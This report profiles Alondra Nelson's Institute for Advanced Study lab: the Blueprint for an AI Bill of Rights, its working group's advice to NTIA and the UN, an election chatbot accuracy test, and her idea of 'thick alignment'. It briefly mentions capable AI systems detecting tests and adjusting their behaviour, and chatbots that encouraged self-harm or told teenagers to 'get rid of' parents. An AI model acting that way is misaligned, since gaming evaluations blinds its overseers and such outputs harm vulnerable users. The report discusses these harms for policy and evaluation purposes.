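# Alondra Nelson's Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab at the Institute for Advanced Study

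## The lab and the AI Bill of Rights that preceded it

The Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab is a small social science group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, founded and directs it. Its researchers study how new technologies affect people's civil, political and social rights, and much of their work concerns artificial intelligence. The lab convenes experts who advise governments on AI, and it helped test chatbots on election questions. Nelson argues for a broader idea of AI safety, which she calls thick alignment, and criticises the Trump administration's AI policy. Much of this goes back to the October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which her team wrote in the White House before the lab existed.

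The Institute is an independent research centre. It is in the same town as Princeton University but is "not affiliated" with it, as Nelson told Flores in *Bridging Science & Society* (2024). Its founders wanted scholars to pursue knowledge without regard to immediate usefulness, so a lab that writes policy advice is slightly unusual there. The lab belongs to the School of Social Science. It is not connected to the Institute's Nelson Center for Collaborative Research, which is named after a different Nelson.

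### A small lab on foundation money

The lab appears to have been founded in 2023. Nelson left the White House on February 10 of that year. The Institute's announcement of her return, *Alondra Nelson to Conclude Distinguished Term at White House*, describes the theme year on digital and other "platforms" that she would lead but does not mention a lab. The earliest dated trace of the lab is a $500,000 grant for it that the Heising-Simons Foundation lists under 2023. Nelson's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a Heising-Simons grant for the lab under 2024. This is presumably the same grant, so the lab may have been little more than a plan for its first months.

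Nelson started the lab to ask what innovation is for. In Nelson and Green's *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), a podcast conversation at the University of Oxford, she said the lab is about society's aspirations for innovation, and that these ought to include more justice, inclusion and equality.

Nelson's books cover the Black Panther Party's health activism, including its screening for sickle cell anaemia, and how African Americans have used genetic ancestry tests. Her work on genetics led her to large datasets and then to AI. She joined the Institute's faculty in 2019. By then she was interviewing Obama-era science officials for a book, and some of them later brought her into Biden's campaign, as she told Ghaziani in *Lead with Your Heart* (2024). From 2021 to 2023 she worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president.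 She was deputy director for science *and society*, a post the administration had retitled from deputy director for science. She also ran the office for eight months.

The lab's roster is short and changes often. The Institute for Advanced Study's undated *Affiliates* list has eleven names: Nelson, an academic assistant, two research associates, an adviser on global affairs, a fellow, and five "members", the Institute's word for visiting scholars. The list probably dates from 2024, because Civic Science Fellows includes the fellow, computer scientist Christine Custis, in that year's class. By 2025, Falling Walls, a science conference, listed her as lab manager.

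On its page, *ST&SV Lab*, the lab thanks nine outside funders: the Sloan, Doris Duke, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kavli, Rita Allen and Surdna foundations, and Omidyar Network. The Institute also contributes. No AI developer is on the list. Nelson has sat on the MacArthur Foundation's board since 2024, though it had already given her a grant in 2023. The Ford Foundation is paying $250,000 in core support from October 2025 to September 2027, with an emphasis on AI.

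The lab's current projects cover the political economy of AI and the cumulative impact of algorithmic systems, as well as the democratic governance of research, according to the Institute's profile *Alondra Nelson*. An Institute job advertisement for a 2026 *Civic Science Fellow* describes a project called The Public's Science, which aims for a new "social contract" between researchers and the public that funds them.

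### A year of asking

The Blueprint began as a magazine article. In October 2021, Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, and Nelson published *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* in *Wired*. They argued that the country needed protection from powerful technologies just as it had once needed protection from a powerful government. They suggested a few possible rights: to know when AI influences a decision about you, to be subject only to carefully audited AI, to live free of pervasive surveillance, and to have recourse when an algorithm does harm. To enforce these rights, they suggested, the government could refuse to buy products that violated them, for instance, or Congress could pass new laws. The article ended by asking readers to email comments.

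Fewer people wrote in than the office expected, though Nelson suspects that the White House spam filter caught some of the mail. Her team also held online roundtables on topics such as privacy and health care, and issued a formal request for information on biometric systems like facial recognition. Every Tuesday, each team member kept two hours free for anyone who wanted to talk. Companies, academics, rabbis and high school students took up the offer.

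Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) write in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the post that announced the result, that the office had heard from "hundreds of people" by the end. That is a lot of meetings for a small office, but the participants were a self-selected few hundred out of some 330 million Americans. The exercise therefore shows what engaged people worried about and little about how common those worries were. Nelson told Green that nothing in the document was new to AI policy, and that what mattered was that the White House was saying it.

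### Five principles and one mortgage

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles:

- Safety: a system should work as intended and not endanger people.
- Discrimination: it should not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of race, sex, age, disability or the like.
- Privacy: people should have a say over data about them, and developers should gather no more than the task needs.
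- Notice: people should know when a system is at work and why it reached its result.
- A human alternative: people should be able to turn to a person, either from the start or when something goes wrong.

The principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical services. OSTP's examples include credit, so the principles would cover bank software that turns down someone's mortgage application.

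Under the first principle, the bank should have tested the software long before this person applied, in conditions close to real use, and compared the results with those of the loan officers it was meant to replace. If the software did worse, the bank should have been prepared not to use it. The data had to be relevant to the task, and a historical correlation with repayment was not enough to prove relevance. Outside evaluators should have had access to the system.

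Now suppose the software gave weight to the applicant's zip code. Lander and Nelson had used this example in 2021, when they warned that a mortgage algorithm can infer race and poverty from an address and so perpetuate old housing discrimination. Under the discrimination principle, the bank should look for such proxies, measure differences in outcome between groups before and after launch, and publish an assessment where possible. OSTP could point to a real lending system that was much more likely to quote applicants from historically Black colleges a higher price for refinancing a student loan, even after controlling for other credit factors.

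Data privacy limits what the bank may enter into the software. OSTP treats personal finance as a sensitive domain, where a company should use data only for necessary functions. The bank should collect only what the mortgage decision requires and ask permission in language the applicant can understand.

The principle of notice and explanation applies to the refusal letter. The applicant should learn that software played a part, who is responsible for it, and how and why it led to a refusal. This holds even when the software was only one of several inputs.

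Finally, the applicant should be able to reach a person who can reconsider the case and fix a mistake promptly. The right to opt out of the software from the start is weaker, because OSTP offers it only "where appropriate", which gives the bank wide discretion to refuse.

Every duty in this example is phrased as a "should". OSTP states that the Blueprint creates no enforceable right, so the applicant could not sue under it. American lenders already had to give reasons for refusing credit, but that duty came from Congress, through the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s statute.

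### The objections

The lack of legal force drew the most comment. The HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) called the word "blueprint" a step back from what the White House had first promised. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the principles were not enforceable. A headline in *Wired*, which had carried the original article, called the result toothless against Big Tech. The comparison with 2021 supports these criticisms, because OSTP attached neither the purchasing ban nor any of the other proposed measures to the final text.

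In OSTP's defence, an advisory office cannot regulate banks, though this meant that the protections depended on what other people did next. OSTP conceded in *Relationship to Existing Law and Policy* that some of them would need new laws. The White House announced a set of agency actions on the same day, which Nelson and colleagues called "only a down payment".

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, criticized the document from the other side. He called it an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights, arguing that laws against discrimination already apply to software. He is partly right about the mortgage applicant, as the credit statute shows. OSTP agreed that some of the document's principles restated existing law. The case for the document rests on the others, such as testing before launch and published assessments.

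The gap for police and security agencies is harder to defend. OSTP wrote that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of law enforcement, national security or intelligence agencies, and that police may need to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. It defended this by saying that these agencies remain under judicial oversight and have their own AI ethics rules. Yet some of OSTP's most striking examples came from law enforcement, including an algorithm that kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods and a federal tool that overpredicted reoffending for some groups of colour. The announcement dedicated the Blueprint to, among others, fathers wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition, whose protection was the most heavily qualified.

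The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights defines "automated system" broadly, as "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to make or aid decisions, among other things. Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet. A legal commentary on Litigation Conferences observed that OSTP had sidestepped the argument then under way in Europe over what counts as AI. OSTP did so deliberately, because simple tools can do the same harm as sophisticated ones. It required a meaningful effect on people's lives in order to exclude trivial software. The broad definition seems better, at least for lending, where a mortgage refusal based on a crude scoring formula is as final as one based on a neural network. But OSTP never set a threshold for "meaningful", and a regulator would have needed one.

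### What became of it

The Blueprint came closest to having legal force through Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. Data & Society's *Alondra Nelson* calls it a "cornerstone" of that order, which is generous given the order's text. Nelson advises Data & Society, a research institute. Biden told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, to require practices including public consultation, checks for discrimination, notice, monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions wherever government AI affects people's rights or safety. He described these practices as derived from the Blueprint and from a risk framework by the government's standards institute.

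The budget office issued the rules in March 2024. Agencies had until December 1 of that year to bring their systems into compliance or stop using them, unless they had a waiver or extension. The rules presumed that certain uses, including mortgage underwriting, affected rights, but they covered only federal agencies, so private banks did not have to change their practices.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and his budget office replaced the rules in April. For "high-impact" uses, the new rules kept testing before launch, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal, but dropped the separate duties to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and to offer an opt-out. Several of the Blueprint's safeguards therefore remained in federal policy, but without its name or most of its civil rights content.

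The Institute for Advanced Study says the principles "informed state legislation" but names no law. In 2023 Connecticut passed a law on its agencies' use of AI and set up a working group to advise on, among other things, a state AI bill of rights based on the Blueprint. California's legislature endorsed the principles the same year in a nonbinding resolution. A New York bill would have turned them into rights for the state's residents, but it did not pass in that session.

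Colorado went furthest. The AI act its governor signed in May 2024 uses OSTP's term "algorithmic discrimination" and defines it very similarly. Where OSTP had written "unjustified different treatment", Colorado's legislators wrote "unlawful differential treatment", which ties the idea to existing discrimination law. They later postponed the date the act would take effect.

As of late 2026, the Blueprint is on an archived White House site under a banner that reads "frozen in time". It has no official standing and, according to its own disclaimer, was never government policy. Nelson maintains that it still serves as "civic infrastructure". In February 2026 she told Green that schools teach it and that Harvard Business School has a case study on it. More importantly, she said, people stuck with a chatbot can learn from it that they are not "wrong or crazy" to expect a human being.

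The evidence supports part of this. Legislators adopted OSTP's vocabulary, and agency rules under two administrations share some of the Blueprint's practices, which is more influence than most white papers have. But Nelson offered no survey or other measurement to support the claim about what ordinary people expect, and people were angry at telephone menus long before 2022. A mortgage applicant who wants reasons from a bank today will still get more help from the 1970s credit statute than from the Blueprint.

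## Advice to the US government and the United Nations

The Blueprint called for outside evaluators to have access to automated systems, but OSTP had no power to grant it. After leaving the White House, Nelson took up the question of who would check AI systems and how. The lab convened the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, whose members sign its recommendations in a personal capacity. Between June 2023 and March 2024, the group sent one paper to the United Nations and two to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that was collecting views on AI accountability.

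### Thirty-seven members

The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group* page lists 37 members. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian are computer scientists who study discrimination and failure in systems already in use. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian also worked on the Blueprint. Deep Ganguli and Samuel Bowman have worked at the AI company Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype and funds research on existential risk. David Krueger, an academic, shares their worries about catastrophe. Other members come from universities, nonprofits and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

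People who work on biased software and people who work on human extinction have often regarded each other as a distraction, so this is an unusual list. In a shared statement, its members call for urgent action on both "present-day harms and neglected risks on the horizon". Almost anyone could sign that, since it does not settle which should come first when money or political attention runs short. The signatures under the specific proposals are more informative. Here is how the nine people named above signed:

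| Paper | Signatories | Discrimination researchers | Company staff | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, June 2023 | 21 | Raji, Friedler | Bowman | none |
| UN, September 2023 | 17 | Raji, Venkatasubramanian | Gabriel | Tallinn |
| NTIA, March 2024 | 23 | Venkatasubramanian | Ganguli | Hendrycks, Tallinn |

The second and third papers therefore brought the camps together on policy. The first is less lopsided than it looks, because Helen Toner and Ben Garfinkel, who also study dangers from advanced AI, signed it. Only eight people, including Nelson and Toner, signed all three papers, while Krueger and Andrew Strait signed none. Some members may have joined after a paper went out, so a missing name does not necessarily mean that the person disagreed.

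### Letting outsiders test AI

In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked how to hold AI developers accountable. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group replied with *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), which contains proposals on evaluation, access and disclosure.

Evaluation starts with what a system can do, both in ordinary use and when someone tries hard to draw out more, for instance by training it further. Testers should then check its robustness, meaning whether it still behaves acceptably in bad conditions, such as when it encounters a group of people poorly represented in its training data. They should also forecast its impact on people before launch and assess that impact again afterward.

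The group acknowledged that current evaluations could not give credible assurance in many settings, and that highly capable systems were increasingly able to detect what a test was for and adjust their behaviour. This warning came early for a government filing. It also slightly weakens the rest of the paper, because the usefulness of access and disclosure is limited by the quality of the tests.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the mortgage software marks down certain neighbourhoods. The company that sells it may forbid audits in its terms of use and may sue a researcher who goes ahead. The group wanted the government to require technical access to AI used in high-stakes areas, typically through a controlled interface, and to encourage it elsewhere with tax breaks or contracts. A narrow "safe harbour" would protect researchers who audit in good faith from undue liability and retaliation.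 Companies would also get protection if they fixed what the audit found. The group modelled this condition on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also entitles refused mortgage applicants to reasons.

It was more cautious about the "no audit" clauses themselves, calling them a significant barrier but asking the government only to "carefully scrutinize" them and weigh the pros and cons of a ban. Perhaps the signatories, who included company staff, would not agree to anything stronger.

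Under the disclosure proposals, the mortgage software's developer would publish standard documentation and its test results. Policymakers might also require auditors to report to a regulator, or set up a public registry of audit reports. Incident databases would let people track harms across companies. Independent parties would certify systems, and federal agencies could require certification for the systems they buy. The group also suggested that agencies buying an AI system hire an independent evaluator through the same procurement process, as the Defense Department had arranged to do. Both ideas use the government's purchasing power, as Lander and Nelson had suggested in 2021.

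Some respondents to NTIA wanted the government to do less. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, argued for market-based accountability, such as audits that companies choose to undergo to attract customers. But companies write contracts against being audited, which weakens this argument. Cost is a better objection. The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which might put a start-up out of business, though a large developer could easily afford it. To address this, the group proposed affordable certification fees and a fund jointly financed by government and industry, but it gave no figures.

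### What NTIA took up

NTIA received more than 1,400 comments. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) presented the agency's conclusions and cited the working group in at least 13 footnotes. The closest link is in the discussion of registries, where Goodman quoted the group on why incident databases are useful, borrowed its wording for a publicly accessible registry of audit reports, and suggested that the federal government maintain both. She cited no other commenter in the passage on the audit registry. This is good evidence that the report took at least one idea from the group's paper.

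Most of the other similarities are weaker evidence. NTIA and the group both wanted independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, better access for researchers, and sound AI practices from government suppliers, but so did many others. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) lists access and independent evaluation among the areas of significant agreement in the comments. Several commenters had requested safe harbours, about which Goodman said only that the options deserved thorough examination.

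A footnote citing the group does not always mean that the agency had adopted its position, or even described it quite accurately. Goodman cited the group's certification proposal as an example of support for government licensing, or at least deep review, of high-risk models before release. The group had asked for certification by independent third parties, which is a milder measure.

NTIA advises the executive branch and could not have enacted any of this itself. Its recommendations could at most influence other agencies, as Serena Oduro of Data & Society noted in Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024). Even the audit registry, the group's clearest success, was only a proposal that the group had passed to NTIA, another adviser.

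### Does AI need its own UN agency?

In mid-2023, the idea of an international agency for AI was popular. OpenAI's leaders had suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had said he would favour the idea. When Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called for papers, the group advised him to look first at what already existed.

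In *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group argued that there were already plenty of AI principles but too few concrete steps to carry them out. It asked the UN to begin by reviewing which international organisations could take on more AI work within their existing mandates. It cited the OECD and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, as models for turning principles into guidelines. The signatories included Karine Perset of the OECD and Stephanie Ifayemi of the Partnership on AI, so the group was praising organisations to which some of its own signatories belonged.

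The group's second proposal was "policy interoperability", in which countries would choose their own rules, priorities, and thresholds for fairness and safety, but recognise one another's rules where these met a common minimum. A developer whose system had passed a technical assessment in one country might not need to repeat it in another. The group modelled this on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets minimum safety standards for aviation and audits whether states comply.

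Finally, the group said anyone proposing a new UN body should be able to explain what gap it would fill. Where a full analysis was necessary, the UN would list gaps and overlaps by theme, survey what existing organisations were doing about each, and then decide where it could add something. This is sensible, but the group also listed the areas it thought suited the UN, which makes the process less selective because they cover so much. They include biosecurity, human rights, climate, economic development and global health.

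The main argument for a new agency is that it could have powers that existing bodies lack. The OECD can publish guidelines, but it cannot demand to see what is running in a data centre. Cooperation among willing organisations would not cover a government or company that secretly trains a hazardous model. A treaty could give inspectors the right to check. But treaties take years, and the countries with the most advanced AI would have to consent to inspections. The group raised the objection about time, and accepted that new institutions might be justified in some cases.

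However, ICAO is an awkward example for the group to use, because governments created this specialised agency by treaty in the 1940s to deal with a fast-growing technology. If AI is to have minimum standards and audits of whole countries, somebody must write the standards and send the auditors, and the group did not say who. Its advice works better as a way to start quickly than as an argument that existing bodies will be enough.

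### From the advisory body to the panel

In October 2023, less than a month after the group sent its paper, Guterres appointed Nelson to his High-level Advisory Body on AI. Tallinn and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who is also in the working group, joined her. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members proposed lighter institutions than a new agency, including an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange on technical standards and a small AI office inside the UN. They said that an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement might become necessary later if the risks grew more serious.

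The advisory body's proposals have much in common with the group's paper. Both start from gaps in existing arrangements and put coordination before a new regulator. Three people served on both bodies, and Gill, who had received the paper, was also on the advisory body, so the group's ideas could have reached it that way. But the advisory body had about forty members and consulted widely, and many governments already wanted to avoid a powerful new agency. Influence is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence in Goodman's footnotes.

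UN member states accepted the panel and the dialogue in principle that month, then had to decide how much say governments should have over the scientists. Under a March 2025 draft, the General Assembly would have elected a committee of 40 people, alongside 20 experts chosen by the secretary-general. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted to give the 40 seats to states instead, which would approve the experts' annual report and could change its wording by a two-thirds vote. They thought this would make governments take the findings seriously, and pointed to ICAO, where a council of 36 states appoints the technical commission. The obvious risk is that states with something to hide could vote to change the scientific findings.

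The General Assembly chose a simpler design in August 2025, with a single panel of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. It approved the members in February 2026 over American opposition, and scheduled the first global dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others. Neither can inspect a laboratory or audit a country, so the part of the group's proposal that drew on ICAO has not been carried out.

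### Open models, with some delay

The group's last paper was about open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model. In June 2023 the group had set this subject aside, except to say that security might require limiting access to trusted people. By March 2024 it was friendlier to openness. The signatories had also changed. Nathan Lambert, Rishi Bommasani and Andrew Trask, who have all worked on open models or on ways of sharing AI more widely, signed only this paper. Hendrycks signed it too, which makes the shift more striking.

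The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, in *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models* (2024), recommended a policy bias towards openness combined with "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release, rather than wholesale restrictions. Open models help outside researchers find flaws and let smaller organisations build on advanced AI. The group added that open models do less to disperse the power of the largest companies than enthusiasts hope, because those companies would still have most of the computing power, data and expertise. Once a developer releases a model's weights, however, it cannot recall them or monitor who uses them, and no later policy can fix this.

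The group treated "open" and "closed" as two ends of a range. A developer can release a model in stages, or let people query and even modify it through a cloud service without handing over the weights. The paper cited research by Irene Solaiman, one of the signatories, that had set out such a range.

The government would also need to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. The group, citing Bommasani, separated four things that such a rule combines: what the government cares about (such as capability), how it measures that (computing operations), the value that counts as too high (10^26), and what happens when a model exceeds it (such as disclosure). Separating them shows where the rule can fail. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2 took far less computing power to train than many prominent language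 models, but the group thought its risks also deserved attention. It therefore wanted regulators to consider a model's performance on tests and how widely society uses it, as well as computing power.

It also proposed a shared database of AI flaws, like the one that cybersecurity specialists use for software vulnerabilities. If one developer discovered a weakness, others with similar models could check for it.

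All this is reasonable, but the group left out the hardest decision, which is how long a delay should last, or what test result should stop a developer from releasing the weights at all. Staged release postpones that decision, while a cloud service avoids it by keeping the model on the developer's servers, where it is still closed in the respect that matters most to advocates of openness. Hendrycks and Lambert could both sign partly because signing didn't require them to agree on that decision.

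NTIA published its answer on July 30, 2024. It embraced openness and called for active monitoring of powerful models, without mandatory restrictions (NTIA, 2024). It also wanted the government to keep a portfolio of risk cases, including unlikely risks and ones that arise from how people and institutions use AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). In some of its firmest language, NTIA recommended audits of certain advanced closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, because they give an early look at what open models will later be able to do.

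The group could be pleased with most of this, but others had made similar arguments. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, also described a gradient of openness and argued for judging open models by the risk they add to what already exists. Their comment and the group's were both dated March 27, and it is hard to tell from the agency's agreement which of its advisers persuaded it, if any did.

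### The public events

Each paper followed a public event. On June 6, 2023, six days before the first paper, four members discussed with Nelson how to steer AI for the public good. On September 20 she led a panel on global governance with the New York Public Library. The speakers were Maria Ressa, the Nobel Prize-winning journalist; Olatunbosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy; the law professor Tim Wu; and Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD. None of them signed the UN paper, but in it, ten days later, the group thanked all four for their insights, so at least this event seems to have influenced the advice.

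The event on open models took place on March 14, 2024, thirteen days before the third paper. Its partner was a museum in Honolulu that belongs to the Doris Duke Foundation, one of the lab's funders. Ganguli, Toner and Schaake were on the panel with a university provost and a schoolteacher.

The Institute for Advanced Study also lists a December 2024 panel with the British Academy on what happens to trust and accountability as people hand more activities over to AI. Participants included Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee of Britain's House of Commons, and Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind, who had signed all three papers.

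No fourth paper seems to have followed. In April 2025 the open-models comment of March 2024 was still the most recent entry on the Institute for Advanced Study's *Papers* list for the group. The list also includes, as related material, a statement Nelson made in her own name in October 2023 to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings between senators and outside experts.

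## What counts as AI safety: the election chatbot test, audits and thick alignment

The working group asked the government to open AI systems to outside testers. In January 2024 the lab and Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom led by the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, ran their own outside test of the information chatbots give people about voting. They called the collaboration the AI Democracy Projects.

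Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) meant the test in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* partly as an argument about safety. Much safety testing at the time was "red teaming", in which testers try to trick a model into producing something dangerous or offensive. Angwin and colleagues wanted to see what went wrong when nobody was trying to trick the models, which is closer to the Blueprint's principle of safe and effective systems. They called their approach sociotechnical because election officials, who know the setting, judged how the models behaved in it.

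### Registering to vote in Nevada

On January 25, 2024, more than 40 state and local election officials, AI researchers, journalists and other experts met at Columbia University. The organisers had built software that sent each question to five models at once: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2, and Mixtral from the French company Mistral. The software used the models' APIs, the interfaces developers use to build a model into their own products. Some questions came from election offices' FAQ pages or recent local controversies, and the experts wrote others.

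Teams of two to six people checked the answers by searching the web and drawing on what the officials knew. They decided by majority vote whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. The analysis covers 130 answers to 26 questions.

The teams rated 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 did best, with five wrong answers out of 26. Claude was wrong nearly half the time, and Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral more than 60% of the time. "Harmful" included anything that might keep people from using their rights. When a team asked where to vote in a mostly Black Philadelphia zip code, for example, Gemini replied that no voting precinct had that zip code.

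One question was how to register to vote in Nevada. All five models gave answers of four to six steps, and the team rated every answer inaccurate. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, but four of the models left this out and gave a deadline weeks before the election. A Nevadan who asked ten days before the election would have concluded it was too late to register. "It scared me," said Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, who took part in the testing.

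Llama 2 did mention same-day registration but added that voters needed proof of residency, when a driver's licence is enough. That error would have made someone look for a utility bill they didn't need, whereas the other four answers could have kept someone from voting. The raters could only answer yes or no, so all five errors counted the same.

The raters also seem to have made a mistake. They marked GPT-4 down for saying that people a court has found mentally incompetent cannot vote, reasoning that Nevada requires no mental health assessment. But Nevada's constitution does bar such people from voting, so GPT-4 was probably right about that, though it was still wrong about the deadline.

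Angwin and colleagues acknowledged most of the test's weaknesses. The sample was small and not representative, and with 26 questions per model, a single answer moves a model's score by almost four points. The testers could see whose model they were rating, and teams disagreed about what "biased" meant. The test also had no comparison group. Nobody systematically put the same questions to a search engine, so the test cannot show whether voters who used a chatbot would have been worse informed than those who didn't.

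Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, made a different objection. He called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 is a model for developers and the public would use Meta AI, a separate chatbot. He said that when Meta tried the same questions there, most of the answers directed people to official sources. Angwin and colleagues replied that voters may well use the developer version without knowing it, through other companies' apps. Llama 2 was already running in chatbots from Perplexity Labs and Poe.

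Meta was right that nobody can read Meta AI's error rate off Llama 2's. Anthropic, too, was about to add a pop-up that sent Claude's users to a voting guide, and it would not have appeared through the API. But "meaningless" goes too far, since Meta was leaving safety to developers and giving them little help with elections. Roberts was not sure whether Meta's guide for them mentioned elections at all, as Burke (2024) reported in *'The chatbots are not ready for primetime'*, and it did not. (Burke, an Associated Press journalist, is also on the list of testers, so the story is not quite independent coverage.)

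The lab and Proof News ran a second test shortly before the November 2024 election, with the Spanish-language fact-checkers Factchequeado. They found errors in more than half of the answers in Spanish and 43% of those in English. The models in both tests are now long out of date, so the percentages don't show how accurate a chatbot's answers to a Nevadan would be in late 2026. The method could be used again on newer models, though it is slow. A room full of officials took a whole day to rate 130 answers.

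### Eleven authors in Princeton

In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, computer scientist Danaé Metaxa defines an AI audit as systematically probing a system and measuring its outputs, without needing to see inside it. The election test fits this definition. Metaxa, Nelson and nine co-authors met at Marquand House in Princeton in 2024 to work on a book about the method, and they call themselves the Marquand House Collective. MIT Press published the book, *Auditing AI* by Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, in April 2026, and it is free to read online.

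The book is only partly the lab's work. The University of Michigan's ESC Center commissioned it, according to the centre's *Auditing AI Book Released*. Some of the book's authors coined the term "algorithm audit" in 2014, long before the lab existed.

According to the book, an audit begins with measuring outputs. Auditors then have to interpret the results, and somebody has to choose what to do about them. Each of these stages gets a chapter, and another chapter covers the wider system of auditors that would make such checks routine. By this standard, the election test was strong on measurement and openness, since the organisers published every question, answer and rating, but weaker on what followed. All five companies received their results. Google and OpenAI promised to keep improving, but Meta rejected the analysis, Mistral never replied, and nobody could make any of them act.

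One of the book's main cases is Life Years from Transplant (LYFT), a formula for deciding who should be first in line for a donated kidney. It relied on statistical predictions of how much longer patients would live with a transplant. Auditors asked which predictors went into the formula and who had chosen them, and measured how its effects differed by age, gender, geography and race. According to *Auditing AI*, a glowing review of the book from the scholarly network HASTAC, the auditors' work forced a debate about who deserves the chance to live longer and made the system fairer.

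"Made the system fairer" needs some explanation, because the United States never used LYFT to allocate kidneys. Older patients stood to lose from it, and after years of argument the national transplant network adopted a different formula in 2014. Auditors were only one of the groups involved in that argument. Still, the case supports the testing before launch that the Blueprint calls for, since a formula is much easier to drop before it is in use.

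Another of the book's cases is SABRE, an airline booking system built by American Airlines that showed travel agents American's flights first. Rival airlines complained. In 1983 American's president, Robert Crandall, told the Civil Aeronautics Board that this preferential display was the whole competitive reason for building the system. The board banned such bias the following year, which it could do because it regulated airlines. No agency had comparable power over the five companies in the election test.

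### Thin and thick

Nelson's broader idea of safety, thick alignment, dates from a lecture she gave at Oxford one October, probably in 2023. The name comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, the first professor in the Institute's School of Social Science, who borrowed the idea of "thick description" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's example was a boy who rapidly closes one eye. A thin description records the movement of the eyelid, while a thick one records whether the boy was twitching, winking at a friend or making fun of somebody else's wink. An observer has to understand the people involved to know which it was.

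In AI, "thin" alignment means encoding values into a model by technical means. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* reports that Nelson accepts this is hard and important but calls it "much too narrow" a response. A thick approach would also study how people use a system, who profits from it, who has power over whom, and what the system means to its users. She later called thin alignment the "bare minimum" in her conversation with Green, published in February 2026.

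Her main example there is the companion chatbot. Some young people have become deeply attached to chatbots, and in some cases this has led to self-harm or suicide. Nelson told Green that those chatbots had presumably passed some safety testing, and that they gave fairly reliable outputs for most inputs. But people were also using them for therapy and company, which is a very human thing to do, and developers could have foreseen it.

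Nelson's *An ELSI for AI* (2025), a column in *Science*, opens with cases from that summer. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide. A psychiatrist had found therapy chatbots that posed as licensed therapists and encouraged troubled teenagers to "get rid of" their parents. Nelson concedes that nobody has comprehensive data on how often AI fails, either in absolute terms or compared with how often it works.

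These are not obviously failures of a *thin* approach. If a chatbot encourages suicide when its developer wants it to refuse, the developer has an ordinary technical alignment problem, which better training might fix without any anthropology. Nelson's argument is stronger for harms that an engineer checking answers one at a time would miss, such as a lonely teenager's slow withdrawal from other people over months of polite conversation with a chatbot.

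Other researchers have used Geertz's ideas differently. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025), a position paper with a co-author at Google DeepMind, argues, much as Nelson might, that thin, numerical descriptions strip human activity of its meaning. But it also argues that language models could help fix this, because they work in words and can handle cultural context on a very large scale.

### A genome project for chatbots

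Nelson proposes as a model the Human Genome Project's ethics programme, known as ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications). In the 1990s, the US government agencies paying to map human DNA also paid philosophers, lawyers and social scientists to study how the map might affect people. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how ELSI grew into an international field of study, with public funding that continued long after the map was finished. For AI, Nelson asks for ethics research built into the work, steady funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence.

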